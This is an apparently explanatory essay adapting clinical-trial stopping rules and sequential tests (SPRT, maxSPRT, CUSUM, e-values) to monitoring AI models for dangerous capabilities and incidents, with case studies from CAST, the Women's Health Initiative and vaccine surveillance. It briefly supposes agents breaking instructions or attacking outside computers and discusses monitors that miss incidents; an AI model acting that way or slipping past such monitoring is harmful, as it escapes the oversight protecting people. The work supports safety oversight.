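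Developers should calculate the miss rate as if they might overrule an alarm and keep testing. If the calculation assumes that an alarm ends testing but they continue anyway, a dangerous model that triggered the alarm could still pass, and the real miss rate would be higher than the stated one. Non-binding futility rules use the same reasoning to control the false-positive rate.

Neither boundary removes the trade-off between the two errors. Lowering the limits on both requires more data. The guarantee covers only errors due to chance, not those due to weak elicitation.

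### Checking the rule before the first look

In its E20 draft, the FDA asks sponsors to specify the number and timing of interim looks, the rule for acting on them and the statistical methods before a trial starts. The draft focuses on preventing false claims that a treatment works, but the FDA also asks sponsors to check that the trial has enough power to detect a real benefit. The draft doesn't recommend particular statistical methods, so it gives no numerical boundary for a developer to copy.

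The International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and industry, endorsed the draft in June 2025, and the FDA published it for comment that September. The draft states that its section on Bayesian methods is not fully agreed. That section allows Bayesian methods to guide interim decisions but still expects sponsors to control false positives, and it warns that a badly chosen prior can undermine that control. In August 2026, the European regulator, EMA, was still asking on its guideline page, *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*, for more examples of where Bayesian methods could be useful. Drug companies have generally praised the draft, but *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that they objected to having to justify adaptive designs more thoroughly than ordinary ones.

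AI developers can apply the draft's advice on simulation directly. A sponsor simulates thousands of trials, applies its rule to each and counts the errors. The draft suggests at least 100,000 simulated trials per scenario when estimating the false-positive rate. A developer could do the same with simulated models, some harmless and some dangerous, and include the correlations between runs seen in past tests. It would learn how often the rule makes each kind of error and how many tasks the rule usually needs.

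Simulation would also show when the standard boundaries don't fit. They are calculated for normally distributed results, which is a poor approximation for rare successes on a small set of tasks. In the earlier example, a tolerable model succeeds on 2% of tasks. Four successes in 50 would then give a z-score of 3.03, which is above Pocock's cutoff of 2.41. The normal approximation puts the chance of getting at least four successes by luck at about 0.1%, but the exact chance is 1.8%. For small samples, the University of Washington recommends calculating an accurate probability and comparing that with the boundary. Pocock's cutoff corresponds to a probability of 0.8%, so four successes would not cross it.

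Results that cross a boundary early also tend to exaggerate the effect, because chance overestimates are more likely to cross it than underestimates. Under the E20 draft, sponsors should use methods that correct for this and report the results both at the interim look and with any data that arrive afterwards. An AI developer has an advantage because it can finish the planned tests after it escalates. The full results will give a fairer estimate of how dangerous the model is than the score that triggered the escalation.

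## What boards did when the evidence was near the line

A monitoring board seldom bases its decision on a crossed boundary alone. Its members also ask whether the data are complete, whether other outcomes agree and whether the result is medically plausible. Four trials are documented well enough to judge whether the boundary changed the board's decision or only helped justify one it would have made anyway.

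### A harm boundary nobody expected to need

CAST enrolled heart attack survivors who had irregular heartbeats with few or no symptoms. Survivors whose hearts often beat irregularly have a fourfold higher risk of death, and doctors were already prescribing drugs to suppress the irregular beats. According to DeMets and Friedman's *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, patients first tried one or more of encainide, flecainide and moricizine. If a drug suppressed at least 80% of the irregular beats, the researchers randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. They planned to enrol 4,400 people and count deaths caused by irregular heartbeats.

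The board added a harm boundary to the investigators' plan and called it advisory, so that the board could stop earlier or later if it saw good reason.

The board first saw results in September 1988, in a table that labelled the groups only Drug X and Drug Y. Three of 576 patients had died suddenly in one group and 19 of 571 in the other. The members had chosen not to know which group was taking the real drugs, so the difference could have been a large benefit or a large harm. Only about 5% of the expected deaths had occurred, and the board decided to meet again in six months.

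The 19 deaths were among patients on the real drugs, and the gap between the groups was wide enough to cross the harm boundary. But clinics had been slow to report deaths. According to DeMets and Friedman, a complete count would have been 22 to 10, which would not have crossed the boundary. For two groups of equal size, a rough z-score is the difference between the counts divided by the square root of their sum. The late reports would have cut this score from 3.4 to 2.1. If the board had stopped the trial in September, it would soon have had to defend the decision with weaker evidence.

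By late January 1989 the gap had grown, and the centre handling the data alerted the trial's sponsor. In March the board learned which group was which, and asked for a check of the treatment codes and a search for unreported deaths. When it met again in mid-April, the results had crossed the harm boundary. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators' first paper on the findings, irregular heartbeats had caused death or cardiac arrest in 33 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide and 9 of 725 on placebo. The board recommended stopping both drugs but continuing moricizine, because few patients in that part of the trial had died and the trend slightly favoured the drug. Once the last reports arrived, the count was 43 to 16, so the apparent risk fell from 3.6 to 2.6 times the placebo rate.

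The board would probably have stopped in April even without a boundary, since total deaths were 56 to 22. The boundary could have changed the decision in September, but the board did not apply it. The boundary may have had more influence in the follow-up trial of moricizine. In April 1991, 12 patients on the drug and three on placebo had died suddenly during the first two weeks of treatment. This difference did not cross the boundary, and the board continued the trial for three months. By July the count was 15 to 3, which was statistically significant even after correction for repeated looks. The trial also had less than a 10% chance of showing a long-term benefit, and the board recommended ending it.

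DeMets and Friedman add that the evidence had to convince doctors outside the trial, who might otherwise have kept prescribing the drugs. A developer that adds a misuse filter to its own model doesn't have to convince anyone else, so it can act on weaker evidence. It can also recheck its results in days, compared with about eleven weeks for CAST, and keep the filter on in the meantime.

### A treatment that helped and harmed

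The Women's Health Initiative tested whether hormones prevented heart disease in postmenopausal women. In one of its trials, 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 took oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo, and the researchers planned to follow them for about 8.5 years. They hoped for less heart disease and fewer hip fractures but feared more breast cancer, so the board needed a way to weigh one disease against another.

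*Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes an unusual way to prepare a monitoring plan. Statisticians made up sets of results that the board might see once two-thirds of the data were in. Board members said whether they would stop, continue or be unable to decide in each case, and the statisticians based the plan on their answers.

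Under the plan, the board would consider stopping for harm only if one disease crossed its own harm boundary and a "global index" had a z-score below −1, where negative scores meant harm. The index recorded the first time a woman had any of eight events: heart disease, breast cancer, stroke, a blood clot in the lung, endometrial cancer, colorectal cancer, a hip fracture or death from another cause. Breast cancer was the main safety concern, and its harm boundary was the easiest to cross.

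By late 1999 the board had noticed small increases in heart attacks, strokes and blood clots, none of which crossed a boundary. It had the investigators warn participants in 2000 and 2001 but let the trial continue. NIH's *NHLBI Stops Trial of Estrogen Plus Progestin* (2002) explains that few women had experienced these events and that the balance of risks and benefits was still uncertain.

At the tenth look, in spring 2002, the z-score for breast cancer was −3.19, well past its cutoff of −2.32, and the index was −1.62. The statisticians added two more months of data in case the result was a fluke. The breast cancer score moved to −2.92, still past the cutoff. On 31 May the board unanimously recommended stopping the trial, about three years early.

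*Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reported 166 breast cancers with hormones and 124 with placebo, a 26% higher rate with hormones. Hip fractures were about a third less common with hormones, and total deaths were almost the same. Longer follow-up supported the board. After about 20 years, breast cancer was 28% more common among the women who had taken the combined hormones (Chlebowski et al., 2020).

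The result crossed the boundary only because the researchers had chosen to give later cancers more weight. They expected hormones to take years to cause cancer, so a cancer found after one year counted a tenth as much as one found after ten. In the first year the hormone group had fewer breast cancers, 11 against 17, but in the fifth it had 34 against 12. Without the weights, the z-score at the tenth look was −2.05, short of the cutoff. Similar weights made early harm to the heart harder to see. In the first year, 43 women on hormones developed heart disease, against 23 on placebo. After a 1998 report of an early rise in heart disease in another trial, the board asked for unweighted results as well.

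The boundary seems to have affected when the board acted. The board had known about the harm to the heart and blood vessels for more than two years, but it recommended stopping only when breast cancer crossed its boundary. However, a parallel trial of oestrogen alone ended without any disease crossing its boundary. In late 2003 its unweighted z-score for stroke was −2.69, just short of the cutoff of −2.79. The index was close to neutral, and women on oestrogen had fewer breast cancers than those on placebo. The board could not agree on what to do. The sponsor set up a second committee to review the results, then stopped the trial in February 2004 because of the strokes and the lack of any benefit to the heart.

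Before testing a model, a developer could easily copy the exercise by showing its safety committee several invented sets of scores and asking each member whether to escalate. It should be more careful about copying the index. Weighing benefit against harm makes sense for a hormone pill, which can prevent a fracture and cause a clot in the same woman. But being bad at chemistry doesn't make a model any safer in biology, so a combined score could hide the danger.

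### Deaths without an explanation

Torcetrapib was a Pfizer drug that raised HDL, or "good" cholesterol, which doctors expected to prevent heart attacks. The ILLUMINATE trial tested it in 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. All of them took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and one group also took torcetrapib (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007, *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*). After a year, torcetrapib had raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL, the harmful kind, by 25%.

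The board also monitored deaths from any cause, which had their own harm boundary. By the start of December 2006, 82 people had died on torcetrapib and 51 without it, enough to cross the boundary. Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) reports that the board also found more cardiovascular events and cancers on torcetrapib. The trial's steering committee told Pfizer, which ended the trial.

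The same rough formula gives a z-score of 2.7 for 82 deaths against 51. The researchers had followed the typical patient for 550 days in a trial planned to last about four and a half years, so they had roughly a third of the planned data. An O'Brien–Fleming boundary would have required a z-score of about 3.5 at that point, so the trial would have continued.

In the final analysis, the death rate was 58% higher on torcetrapib (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%), and the rate of major cardiovascular events was 25% higher. Nobody could fully explain the extra deaths. The drug raised blood pressure, but the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) notes that patients with larger increases had lower mortality than those with smaller ones.

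The boundary probably made more difference here than in CAST. The drug was improving cholesterol as intended, and *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics*, a later study of the trial's participants, reports an absolute increase in deaths of only 0.4 percentage points. A board with no boundary could reasonably have waited for another meeting.

Cholesterol mattered only because doctors thought it predicted heart attacks and deaths. Similarly, AI developers use written biology questions to predict how much a model would help someone with laboratory work. If novices completed far more laboratory work with a model than without it, a developer shouldn't dismiss that result because the model did badly on written questions or because nobody understood how it had helped.

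### A benefit too large to believe

AML12, a trial run by Britain's Medical Research Council, compared treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia. One part randomly assigned 1,078 patients to four or five courses of treatment. The monitoring committee reviewed the results twice in 1998. The fifth course appeared to reduce deaths by 53% at the first review (P = 0.003) and by 45% at the second (P = 0.002), but the committee let the comparison continue.

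In *Be sceptical about unexpected large apparent treatment effects* (2003), Keith Wheatley and David Clayton explain that the committee thought the effect was too large to be medically plausible. With more data, the death rate was 9% higher with five courses than with four, with a 95% interval from 13% lower to 37% higher. The researchers found no difference between early and late patients that could explain the change, so the early benefit was most likely due to chance.

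Wheatley and Clayton conclude that boards should not use fixed stopping rules based on a P-value, but AML12 gives that conclusion only limited support. The two early results had z-scores of about 3.0 and 3.1, so a constant cutoff of 3 would have stopped the comparison by the second review. Judging by the widths of the confidence intervals, however, the committee had only about 22% and then 37% of the data in the 2003 analysis. An O'Brien–Fleming boundary would have required z-scores of about 4.4 and 3.3 at those points, so the comparison would have continued both times, as the committee decided. AML12 is therefore a good argument against flat boundaries for benefit, but it doesn't show that a committee needs to overrule a well-chosen boundary.

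A developer might have similar doubts about a test score far above the previous model's. It would then have good reason to look for leaked answers and grading errors and to run new tasks, but little reason to dismiss the score, because AI abilities often improve quickly. The developer can also get new data in days, while the AML12 committee had to wait years.

### How much early stopping exaggerates

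AML12 would have produced a badly exaggerated result if it had stopped in 1998. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler et al., 2010) looked for the same problem across medicine by comparing 91 trials that stopped early for benefit with 424 trials on the same questions that did not stop early. The relative risk in the stopped trials was, on average, 0.71 times the relative risk in the others. If a treatment cut deaths by 20% in the other trials, for example, it would typically have appeared to cut them by about 43% in the stopped trials. The gap was large mainly when the stopped trials had recorded fewer than 500 events, and a formal stopping rule did not reduce it.

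Several statisticians, including Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes, objected in letters to *JAMA* that the comparison was itself biased. Trials with lucky early results are more likely to stop, so those that continue have had worse luck than average and tend to understate the effect.

Suppose many trials test the same effective treatment, and each would have a 90% chance of detecting the effect in a single test on all its data. Each trial also checks its results once, halfway through, and stops if they cross an O'Brien–Fleming boundary. About 31% of the trials stop at that point, and their estimates of the effect are on average 50% too high. The other trials' estimates are on average about 11% too low. Anyone who compares the two groups will conclude that stopping early exaggerates the effect by nearly 70%. Pooling all the trials, weighted by how much data each collected, gives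 the right answer on average. Bassler and colleagues were therefore right that trials stopped early exaggerate effects, but their method overstates the size of the exaggeration.

Early signs of harm are exaggerated for the same reason. The table compares the rates with and without the treatment, first in the data the board saw and then with later data.

| Trial | Outcome | Ratio the board saw | Later ratio |
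|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | Death or cardiac arrest from irregular heartbeats | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Women's Health Initiative, combined hormones | Breast cancer | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| ILLUMINATE | Death from any cause | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| AML12 | Death from any cause | 0.47, then 0.55 | 1.09 |

All three signs of harm were real, but that is partly why these trials are well known. DeMets, Furberg and Friedman describe nine trials of harmful treatments in their casebook, and eight of those trials ended early. Such a collection leaves out trials in which an early sign of harm turned out to be due to chance.

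The stopping boundary affects how much a model's danger is overestimated when it triggers an alarm. In the earlier example of five looks at a dangerous model, if the model crosses a lenient cutoff of 1.28 at the first look, its effect will appear, on average, about 1.5 times as large as it really is. If it crosses the O'Brien–Fleming cutoff of 4.56, the average is 3.3 times, because only an extreme overestimate can get that high so early. A lenient harm boundary therefore leads to smaller overestimates of real dangers, although more of its alarms are false.

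The exaggeration matters most to a developer when the size of the danger determines whether to halt development. When the alarm goes off, the developer can turn on a cheap filter, then wait for the complete results before deciding whether to halt.

### Judgement around the boundary

Boards also looked for agreement between outcomes. In ILLUMINATE, deaths, cardiovascular events and cancers all changed in the same direction, which made chance a less likely explanation. But related outcomes are weaker confirmation than independent ones, because the same patients may account for several of them. Similarly, five biology tests that all depend on a model's skill at troubleshooting provide less evidence than five independent tests.

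Plausibility is a less reliable guide. The harm in CAST was at least as surprising as the benefit in AML12, since doctors had expected the drugs to save lives. If the board had dismissed the harm as implausible, patients would have stayed on drugs that increased their risk of death.

Suppose the AML12 committee had started with a sceptical prior and been 95% sure that a fifth course would neither cut the death rate by more than a quarter nor raise it by more than a third. Combining that prior with the second review lowers the best estimate of the reduction in deaths from 45% to 20%, but still gives a 97% probability of some benefit. The committee could reasonably have doubted the size of the effect, but would have had much less reason to doubt its direction. A developer can likewise doubt that a model is as dangerous as an early score suggests and still have good reason to add safeguards.

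Whether to wait for more data depends on how soon the data will arrive and who is at risk in the meantime. Wittes describes one such decision from her time on the board for CURE, a trial of the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel. At the second look, the results crossed the boundary for benefit, with a z-score of 3.3. But seven patients on the drug had had bleeding in the brain, against one in the comparison group. With only three months left, the board continued the trial. By the end, there had been 7 bleeds inside the skull in the drug group and 5 in the comparison group, and the benefit had held up. Waiting resolved the doubt about safety, but it also kept an effective drug from the comparison group for three more months.

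DeMets and colleagues conclude from 29 such cases that no single rule can replace a committee's judgement. They drew the cases largely from their own and colleagues' experience, so the collection can't show how often judgement did worse than a rule would have. A committee can also use the same considerations to excuse a decision it already wanted to make. A developer can make that harder by writing down beforehand what may delay an alarm and for how long. For example, it could allow its committee one ten-day delay to regrade the results and run 50 new tasks, with the stronger filter on throughout.

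## Watch a continuous stream of incidents

Monitoring boards can schedule their meetings, but evidence about a model in public use arrives every hour. Users report misuse, automated monitors flag suspicious conversations, and staff discover that an agent has broken its instructions. Nobody knows when the next report will come, so a boundary designed for five equally spaced looks doesn't fit. Statisticians have other rules for such data. The oldest comes from factories, where inspectors wanted to stop testing as soon as a batch was clearly good or bad.

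### Wald's test, worked through

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) in the 1940s. The tester chooses a tolerable rate and a dangerous rate beforehand, then updates the likelihood ratio after every observation. Suppose a developer can tolerate a model that does something forbidden in 1 of every 1,000 runs, where a run is one task or conversation, and considers 5 in 1,000 dangerous. An incident is five times as probable at the dangerous rate, while a clean run is very slightly less probable. Taking natural logarithms lets the developer keep a running score by addition:

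an incident adds ln(0.005 / 0.001) = 1.609

a clean run subtracts ln(0.999 / 0.995) = 0.00401

The two error rates set the boundaries. If the developer accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of a miss, Wald's formulas give:

escalate at ln((1 − 0.01) / 0.10) = 2.29

clear at ln(0.01 / (1 − 0.10)) = −4.50

Between the two boundaries, the developer keeps watching. Under a rule-out trigger, it also keeps holding measures on until the score reaches −4.50.

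| Incidents so far | Escalate if clean runs number no more than | Clear once clean runs reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1,122 |
| 1 | – | 1,523 |
| 2 | 230 | 1,924 |
| 3 | 632 | 2,326 |

One incident can't trigger escalation, because 1.609 is below 2.29. It does postpone clearance by 401 clean runs.

The test reaches a verdict after about 690 runs on average for a dangerous model and about 1,690 for a tolerable one. A test with a fixed number of runs would need about 2,300 to meet the same error limits. Wald's formulas are slightly too strict about false alarms, because each incident moves the score in a large jump that usually carries it well past the boundary. In this example, the actual false-alarm rate is about 6% and the miss rate is about 1%.

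The verdict depends heavily on which rate the developer calls dangerous. Suppose a model causes an incident on every 500th run, a rate of 2 in 1,000. If the developer sets the dangerous rate at 5 in 1,000, the model's rate is closer to the tolerable rate than to the dangerous one, and the test clears the model after 3,937 runs. If the developer sets the dangerous rate at 2 in 1,000 instead, the test escalates on the 6,000th run.

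### The version for vaccines

This problem came up at the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of US health plans that works with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. More than 500,000 infants received the rotavirus vaccine Rotashield before its withdrawal in 1999. The vaccine turned out to cause intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, and the network then built a system of weekly checks. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recounts that the researchers first used Wald's test. When they tested one new childhood vaccine for a 20% increase in risk and for a doubling, the same data gave opposite answers.

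Martin Kulldorff, a statistician on the project, developed a replacement that needs no dangerous rate. The maximised sequential probability ratio test (maxSPRT) uses whichever raised rate best fits the data so far. When there are more cases than expected, the score is:

(expected − observed) + observed × ln(observed / expected)

The expected number of cases comes from the background rate, which is how often the illness occurs without the vaccine. Surveillance ends with a signal if the score reaches a cutoff. Otherwise, it ends without a signal when the expected number of cases reaches a limit set in advance.

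The Datalink found a real danger in Rotarix, one of Rotashield's successors. Weintraub, Baggs and colleagues (2014), in *Risk of Intussusception after Monovalent Rotavirus Vaccination*, counted six cases within a week of vaccination among 207,955 doses, when the background rate predicted 0.72. The formula gives (0.72 − 6) + 6 × ln(6 / 0.72), or 7.44. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, calculated cutoffs for a 5% chance of a false alarm. These range from 2.85, for surveillance that ends at one expected case, to 4.32, for surveillance that ends at 1,000 expected cases. Six cases would therefore have been a signal under any of these cutoffs.

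*Intussusception Risk after Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants* (Yih, Lieu and colleagues, 2014), a second study in the same issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, included only about half as many doses of Rotarix as the first. The researchers found no significant increase in intussusception in their main analysis of that vaccine, and said the study was too small to settle the question. Both teams wrote that doctors had to weigh the risk against the benefits of preventing rotavirus.

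To apply the test to a model, a developer uses the tolerable incident rate instead of the background rate. Suppose the developer tolerates 1 incident in 1,000 runs and watches for 5,000 runs, so that five incidents would be expected at the tolerable rate. By Kulldorff and Silva's calculations, the test would catch 98.7% of models with four times the tolerable rate but only 44.7% of models with twice that rate. Finishing the runs without a signal is therefore only weak evidence that a model's rate isn't modestly above the tolerable one, and a developer with a rule-out trigger needs a separate boundary for clearing the model.

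The maxSPRT can also signal on a single case if it comes early enough. In the 5,000-run example, one incident in the first 13 runs would trigger it. Kulldorff and Silva found that requiring at least three cases can improve the test, because giving up the earliest alarms lets the statistician lower the cutoff for later ones. With a limit of 20 expected cases, this change raises the chance of detecting a doubled risk from 92.1% to 93.6% and slightly shortens the average wait. They suggest a minimum of three to six cases for vaccines already in general use.

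### When the rate changes partway

Both tests assume a constant rate. In practice, the rate can change when attackers discover a new jailbreak or an update alters how a model behaves. If a developer kept adding to Wald's score through 10,000 clean runs, the score would fall to about −40, and even 26 incidents in a row would not then bring it up to 2.29.

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, solves this by never letting the score fall below zero:

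new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + change)

The score can change by the same amounts as in Wald's test, 1.609 for an incident and −0.00401 for a clean run. A long safe record does not offset later incidents. The chart has no boundary for clearing a model, and it will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. The developer therefore chooses a cutoff by comparing the average time between false alarms with the average delay in detecting a real change.

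| Cutoff | Average runs before a false alarm, at 1 incident in 1,000 | Average runs to detect a rise to 5 in 1,000, from a score of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2.29 | 5,700 | 480 |
| 4 | 35,000 | 880 |
| 6 | 290,000 | 1,380 |

Raising the cutoff from 2.29 to 6 makes false alarms about 50 times rarer and roughly triples the delay. This is a worthwhile tradeoff for a busy service. At a million runs a day, a cutoff of 6 would still give more than three false alarms daily, while a cutoff of 13 would give about one a year, with a delay of about 3,100 runs, or less than five minutes. A research agent that completes 100 runs a day would take a month to reach 3,100, so its developer should choose a low cutoff and accept more false alarms.

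### Checking after every observation

A board that uses boundaries for planned looks may not call an extra meeting in response to alarming new figures. E-values remove that restriction. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of changes in statistical practice, describes an e-value as a bettor's winnings in a game that is fair if there is no danger.

Suppose the bettor starts with $1. Each incident multiplies the stake by 5, and each clean run multiplies it by 0.996. If the model's true incident rate is the tolerable 1 in 1,000, the bettor breaks even on average, since 0.001 × 5 + 0.999 × 0.996 ≈ 1. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the rate is higher.

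Under Ville's inequality, the chance that luck alone ever raises a $1 stake to $1/α is at most α, however many times anyone checks. For example, the bettor has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $10. If the chance were higher, the bettor could plan to stop at $10 and come out ahead on average, which is impossible in a fair game.

These winnings are the likelihood ratio from Wald's test. Wald's test escalates when the ratio reaches 9.9 and Ville's rule when it reaches 10, so the two trigger at almost the same moment. But Ville's limit holds even without a boundary for clearance, so a developer can watch a model for as long as it stays in use. The developer can also hold an extra review at any time, or stop early for reasons unrelated to the statistics.

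This freedom makes the rule slower in some cases. With a single planned test on 500 runs, the developer could escalate after two incidents, with a 9% chance of a false alarm. The same two incidents raise the e-value only to about 3.4, so the developer would have to keep watching.

Researchers have begun to apply e-values to AI systems. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a betting test to catch companies that misreport how much text they have processed. *E-valuator* (2025) adds one to programs that check an AI agent's work step by step, to limit false alarms. The test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) checks whether a provider has secretly substituted a different model. It needed about 28 queries on average to detect a model of another size from the same family, and it wrongly flagged 0.45% of honest providers, against 2.35% for Wald's test. Despite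 this low false-alarm rate, the test can miss small differences. When the researchers changed only a setting that controls how random the answers are, it detected the change in fewer than 1% of cases within 200 queries.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) studies testers who choose each new case based on earlier results. Ordinary statistical tests don't allow this, but a betting test does, as long as the tester sets each bet before seeing the next result. In simulations, a tester who already knew where a system was weak could prove it with 15 to 25 cases. The researchers also spread the stake over many possible starting points, which helps when a tester takes a while to find the weakness, much as a CUSUM chart helps when the rate rises late. Testers who sampled evenly often passed flawed systems, and the researchers warn that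 such a pass doesn't prove a system is sound.

The guarantee also depends on having the right model of harmless data. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) tested related detectors on real streams of forecasts. The detectors raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every cutoff tried. The forecasts did not meet the statistical assumptions, so changing the detector could not help. In the forecasting system, the automatic response to alarms caused the damage. A developer should first run its rule on old records from a period without known problems and count the alarms.

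None of these projects decided whether a model needed stronger safeguards. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that nobody had yet used such methods to judge the evidence behind AI governance.

### When one incident should suffice

On 13 March 2006, researchers in London gave a new antibody, TGN1412, to humans for the first time. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo, ten minutes apart. Severe headaches began about an hour after the men's infusions. The researchers could dose six more people in an hour, so the first man's reaction came too late to protect most of the others. All six men on the drug were critically ill within 16 hours, and all survived after intensive care.

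The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) points out that a standard test on these results gives a P-value as high as 0.036. Yet nobody doubted that the drug caused the reactions, because such reactions almost never happen to people on a placebo and these came so soon after the infusions.

The likelihood ratio explains why one case can be enough. Suppose a reaction this severe occurs in one in a million people taking a harmless drug and one in ten taking a dangerous one. A single case multiplies the odds of danger by 100,000. Even if researchers had put the probability of danger at 0.1% beforehand, that case would raise it to 99%. An incident in Wald's example multiplies the odds by only five.

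For early trials, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* recommends giving the first dose at each level to one person and waiting before treating the rest. In trials on healthy volunteers, dosing must stop after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or after severe but less serious reactions in two people at the same dose. The protocol must say whether each stop is temporary or final. Dosing can resume without a major change to the protocol if a review finds that conditions written in advance are met.

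A developer can copy both parts. It can release a model to a small group of customers first, then wait as long as its monitors normally need to discover an incident before releasing it more widely. If serious misuse usually takes three weeks to discover, a two-day pilot is too short, like the ten-minute gap between infusions. The developer can also list incidents that are each enough to trigger holding measures, such as a model giving a user a workable plan for a biological weapon, or an agent attacking an outside organisation's computers.

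An incident belongs on that list if a tolerable model would almost never cause it, or if a second such incident could do irreversible harm. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face meets the first condition, and OpenAI's training pauses were a response to that one incident. The report that led the US government to restrict Fable 5 is a weaker case. If Anthropic is right that many weaker models could find the same flaws, the evidence was almost as likely with a harmless model as with a dangerous one, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

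As with test scores, one ambiguous incident may justify a temporary filter but not an indefinite halt to development.

### Incidents that go uncounted

Every rule based on rates needs accurate counts of both incidents and runs, and reports from the public provide neither. Davis lists faults in the voluntary US system for reporting vaccine reactions, including unreported cases, unconfirmed diagnoses and no count of how many people received each vaccine. Complaints about an AI model have the same faults, so they can prompt an investigation but can't be used to calculate a rate.

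Automated monitors do better, but they also miss incidents. If a monitor catches half of them, a dangerous model would appear to cause 2.5 incidents in 1,000 runs, and the Wald test above would clear it 38% of the time instead of 1%. The developer can correct for this by halving both rates in the rule. An incident would still add 1.609, but clearing a model with no detected incidents would take 2,247 runs instead of 1,122. To estimate how much the monitor misses, staff can plant harmless imitations of incidents and have people read a random sample of unflagged runs. If the monitor can't recognise some kind of incident at all, no number of clean runs can rule that kind out.

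Monitors also flag some runs by mistake. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1 run in 1,000, the apparent incident rate for a tolerable model would double, and the chance of a false alarm would rise from about 6% to 39%. Someone should therefore confirm each incident before adding it to the score. If the suspected harm is grave, the stronger safeguards should be on while that person checks.

Reports arrive late, so a recent run may look clean only because nobody has examined it yet. In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) adjusted for this delay by reducing the expected number of cases to the share that would normally have reached the database by the time of the analysis. If 60% of a model's incidents are normally reported within a month, last month's 1,000 runs should count as about 600. Jeong and colleagues checked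 old records month by month, as if the vaccination campaign were still under way. The method gave signals for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, and for severe allergic reactions before Korean regulators had acted on either.

Better monitoring can make a model look more dangerous than its predecessor. When the Vaccine Safety Datalink tested its system on old records, a new whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause more seizures than the one it had replaced, although earlier trials had found the opposite. According to Davis, the health plans had probably become better at recording seizures, and the new vaccine looked safer once the researchers adjusted for that trend. Jeong and colleagues guarded against such errors by also tracking a bowel condition unrelated to vaccination, and found no signal for it. A developer could likewise track reports unrelated to dangerous ability. If those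 reports rise too, the cause is probably a change in reporting.

Usage also changes. Suppose a model causes 5 incidents per 1,000 runs as an agent and 0.1 as a chatbot. If agents grow from 10% of its use to 40%, the overall rate rises from about 0.6 to 2.1 per 1,000 without any change in the model. The extra harm is real, but the remedy may be stronger safeguards for agents alone, so the developer should keep a separate score for each kind of use. More scores would normally mean more false alarms. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) offers a simple solution by averaging the e-values, which produces a valid e-value even when the streams are related. With five kinds of use, one of them would need an e-value of about 50 to bring the average to 10 by itself.

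Incidents also come in clusters. If one user gets the same forbidden answer five times in an afternoon, counting five incidents would add 8.05 to Wald's score, far more than escalation requires, although the user made only one discovery. The effective sample size corrects for the same problem in repeated test runs. The developer can count one incident for each independent cause, such as a new jailbreak or a faulty update, and should group near-identical clean runs in the same way. But the score would then be the same for a jailbreak that spreads to thousands of users as for one that a single person keeps private, although the first does far more harm. The developer therefore needs a separate trigger based on the number of people using a jailbreak.

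## Settle who sees the results and how far the rule binds

Someone still has to count the incidents, apply the cutoff and act on the result. If that person wants to release the model, that preference could bias every judgement they make. Clinical trials reduce this problem by controlling who sees the results and by separating the people who judge them from the people who stand to gain.

### How a trial sets up its board

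A monitoring board works under a charter, a written agreement about its purpose, the questions it has to answer and the recommendations it can make. In its 2024 draft guidance, the FDA asks that every member agree to the charter before the first interim look, and ideally before the first patient enrols. Either the sponsor or the board can write it, but both have to accept it. The charter sets out when the board will meet, how many members must attend, which data they will see, what evidence would justify stopping early and when they can call an extra meeting.

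Members should have no financial ties to the sponsor's direct competitors either, and the FDA considers people known for strong views about the treatment unsuitable in most cases. But a strict test of independence would exclude many of the people who know the subject best, because they have usually worked with somebody in the field. The FDA compromises by letting the sponsor and investigators explain the trial to the board but keeping them out of the sessions where the board compares the groups.

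A separate statistician, who has no vote, prepares the closed report that compares the groups. The FDA thinks this works best if the statistician comes from outside the sponsor's organisation and takes no part in decisions about changing the trial. Labelling the groups A and B doesn't keep the results hidden, because anyone who saw the figures could tell that one group was doing better.

The FDA's 2006 guidance explains why the sponsor shouldn't see these comparisons. Trials sometimes need changes partway through, for example because another study has shown that a different outcome matters more. The sponsor can make such a change without suspicion only if it hasn't seen its own results. Otherwise the results will influence its decision, and outsiders will wonder whether it switched outcomes to rescue a failing drug.

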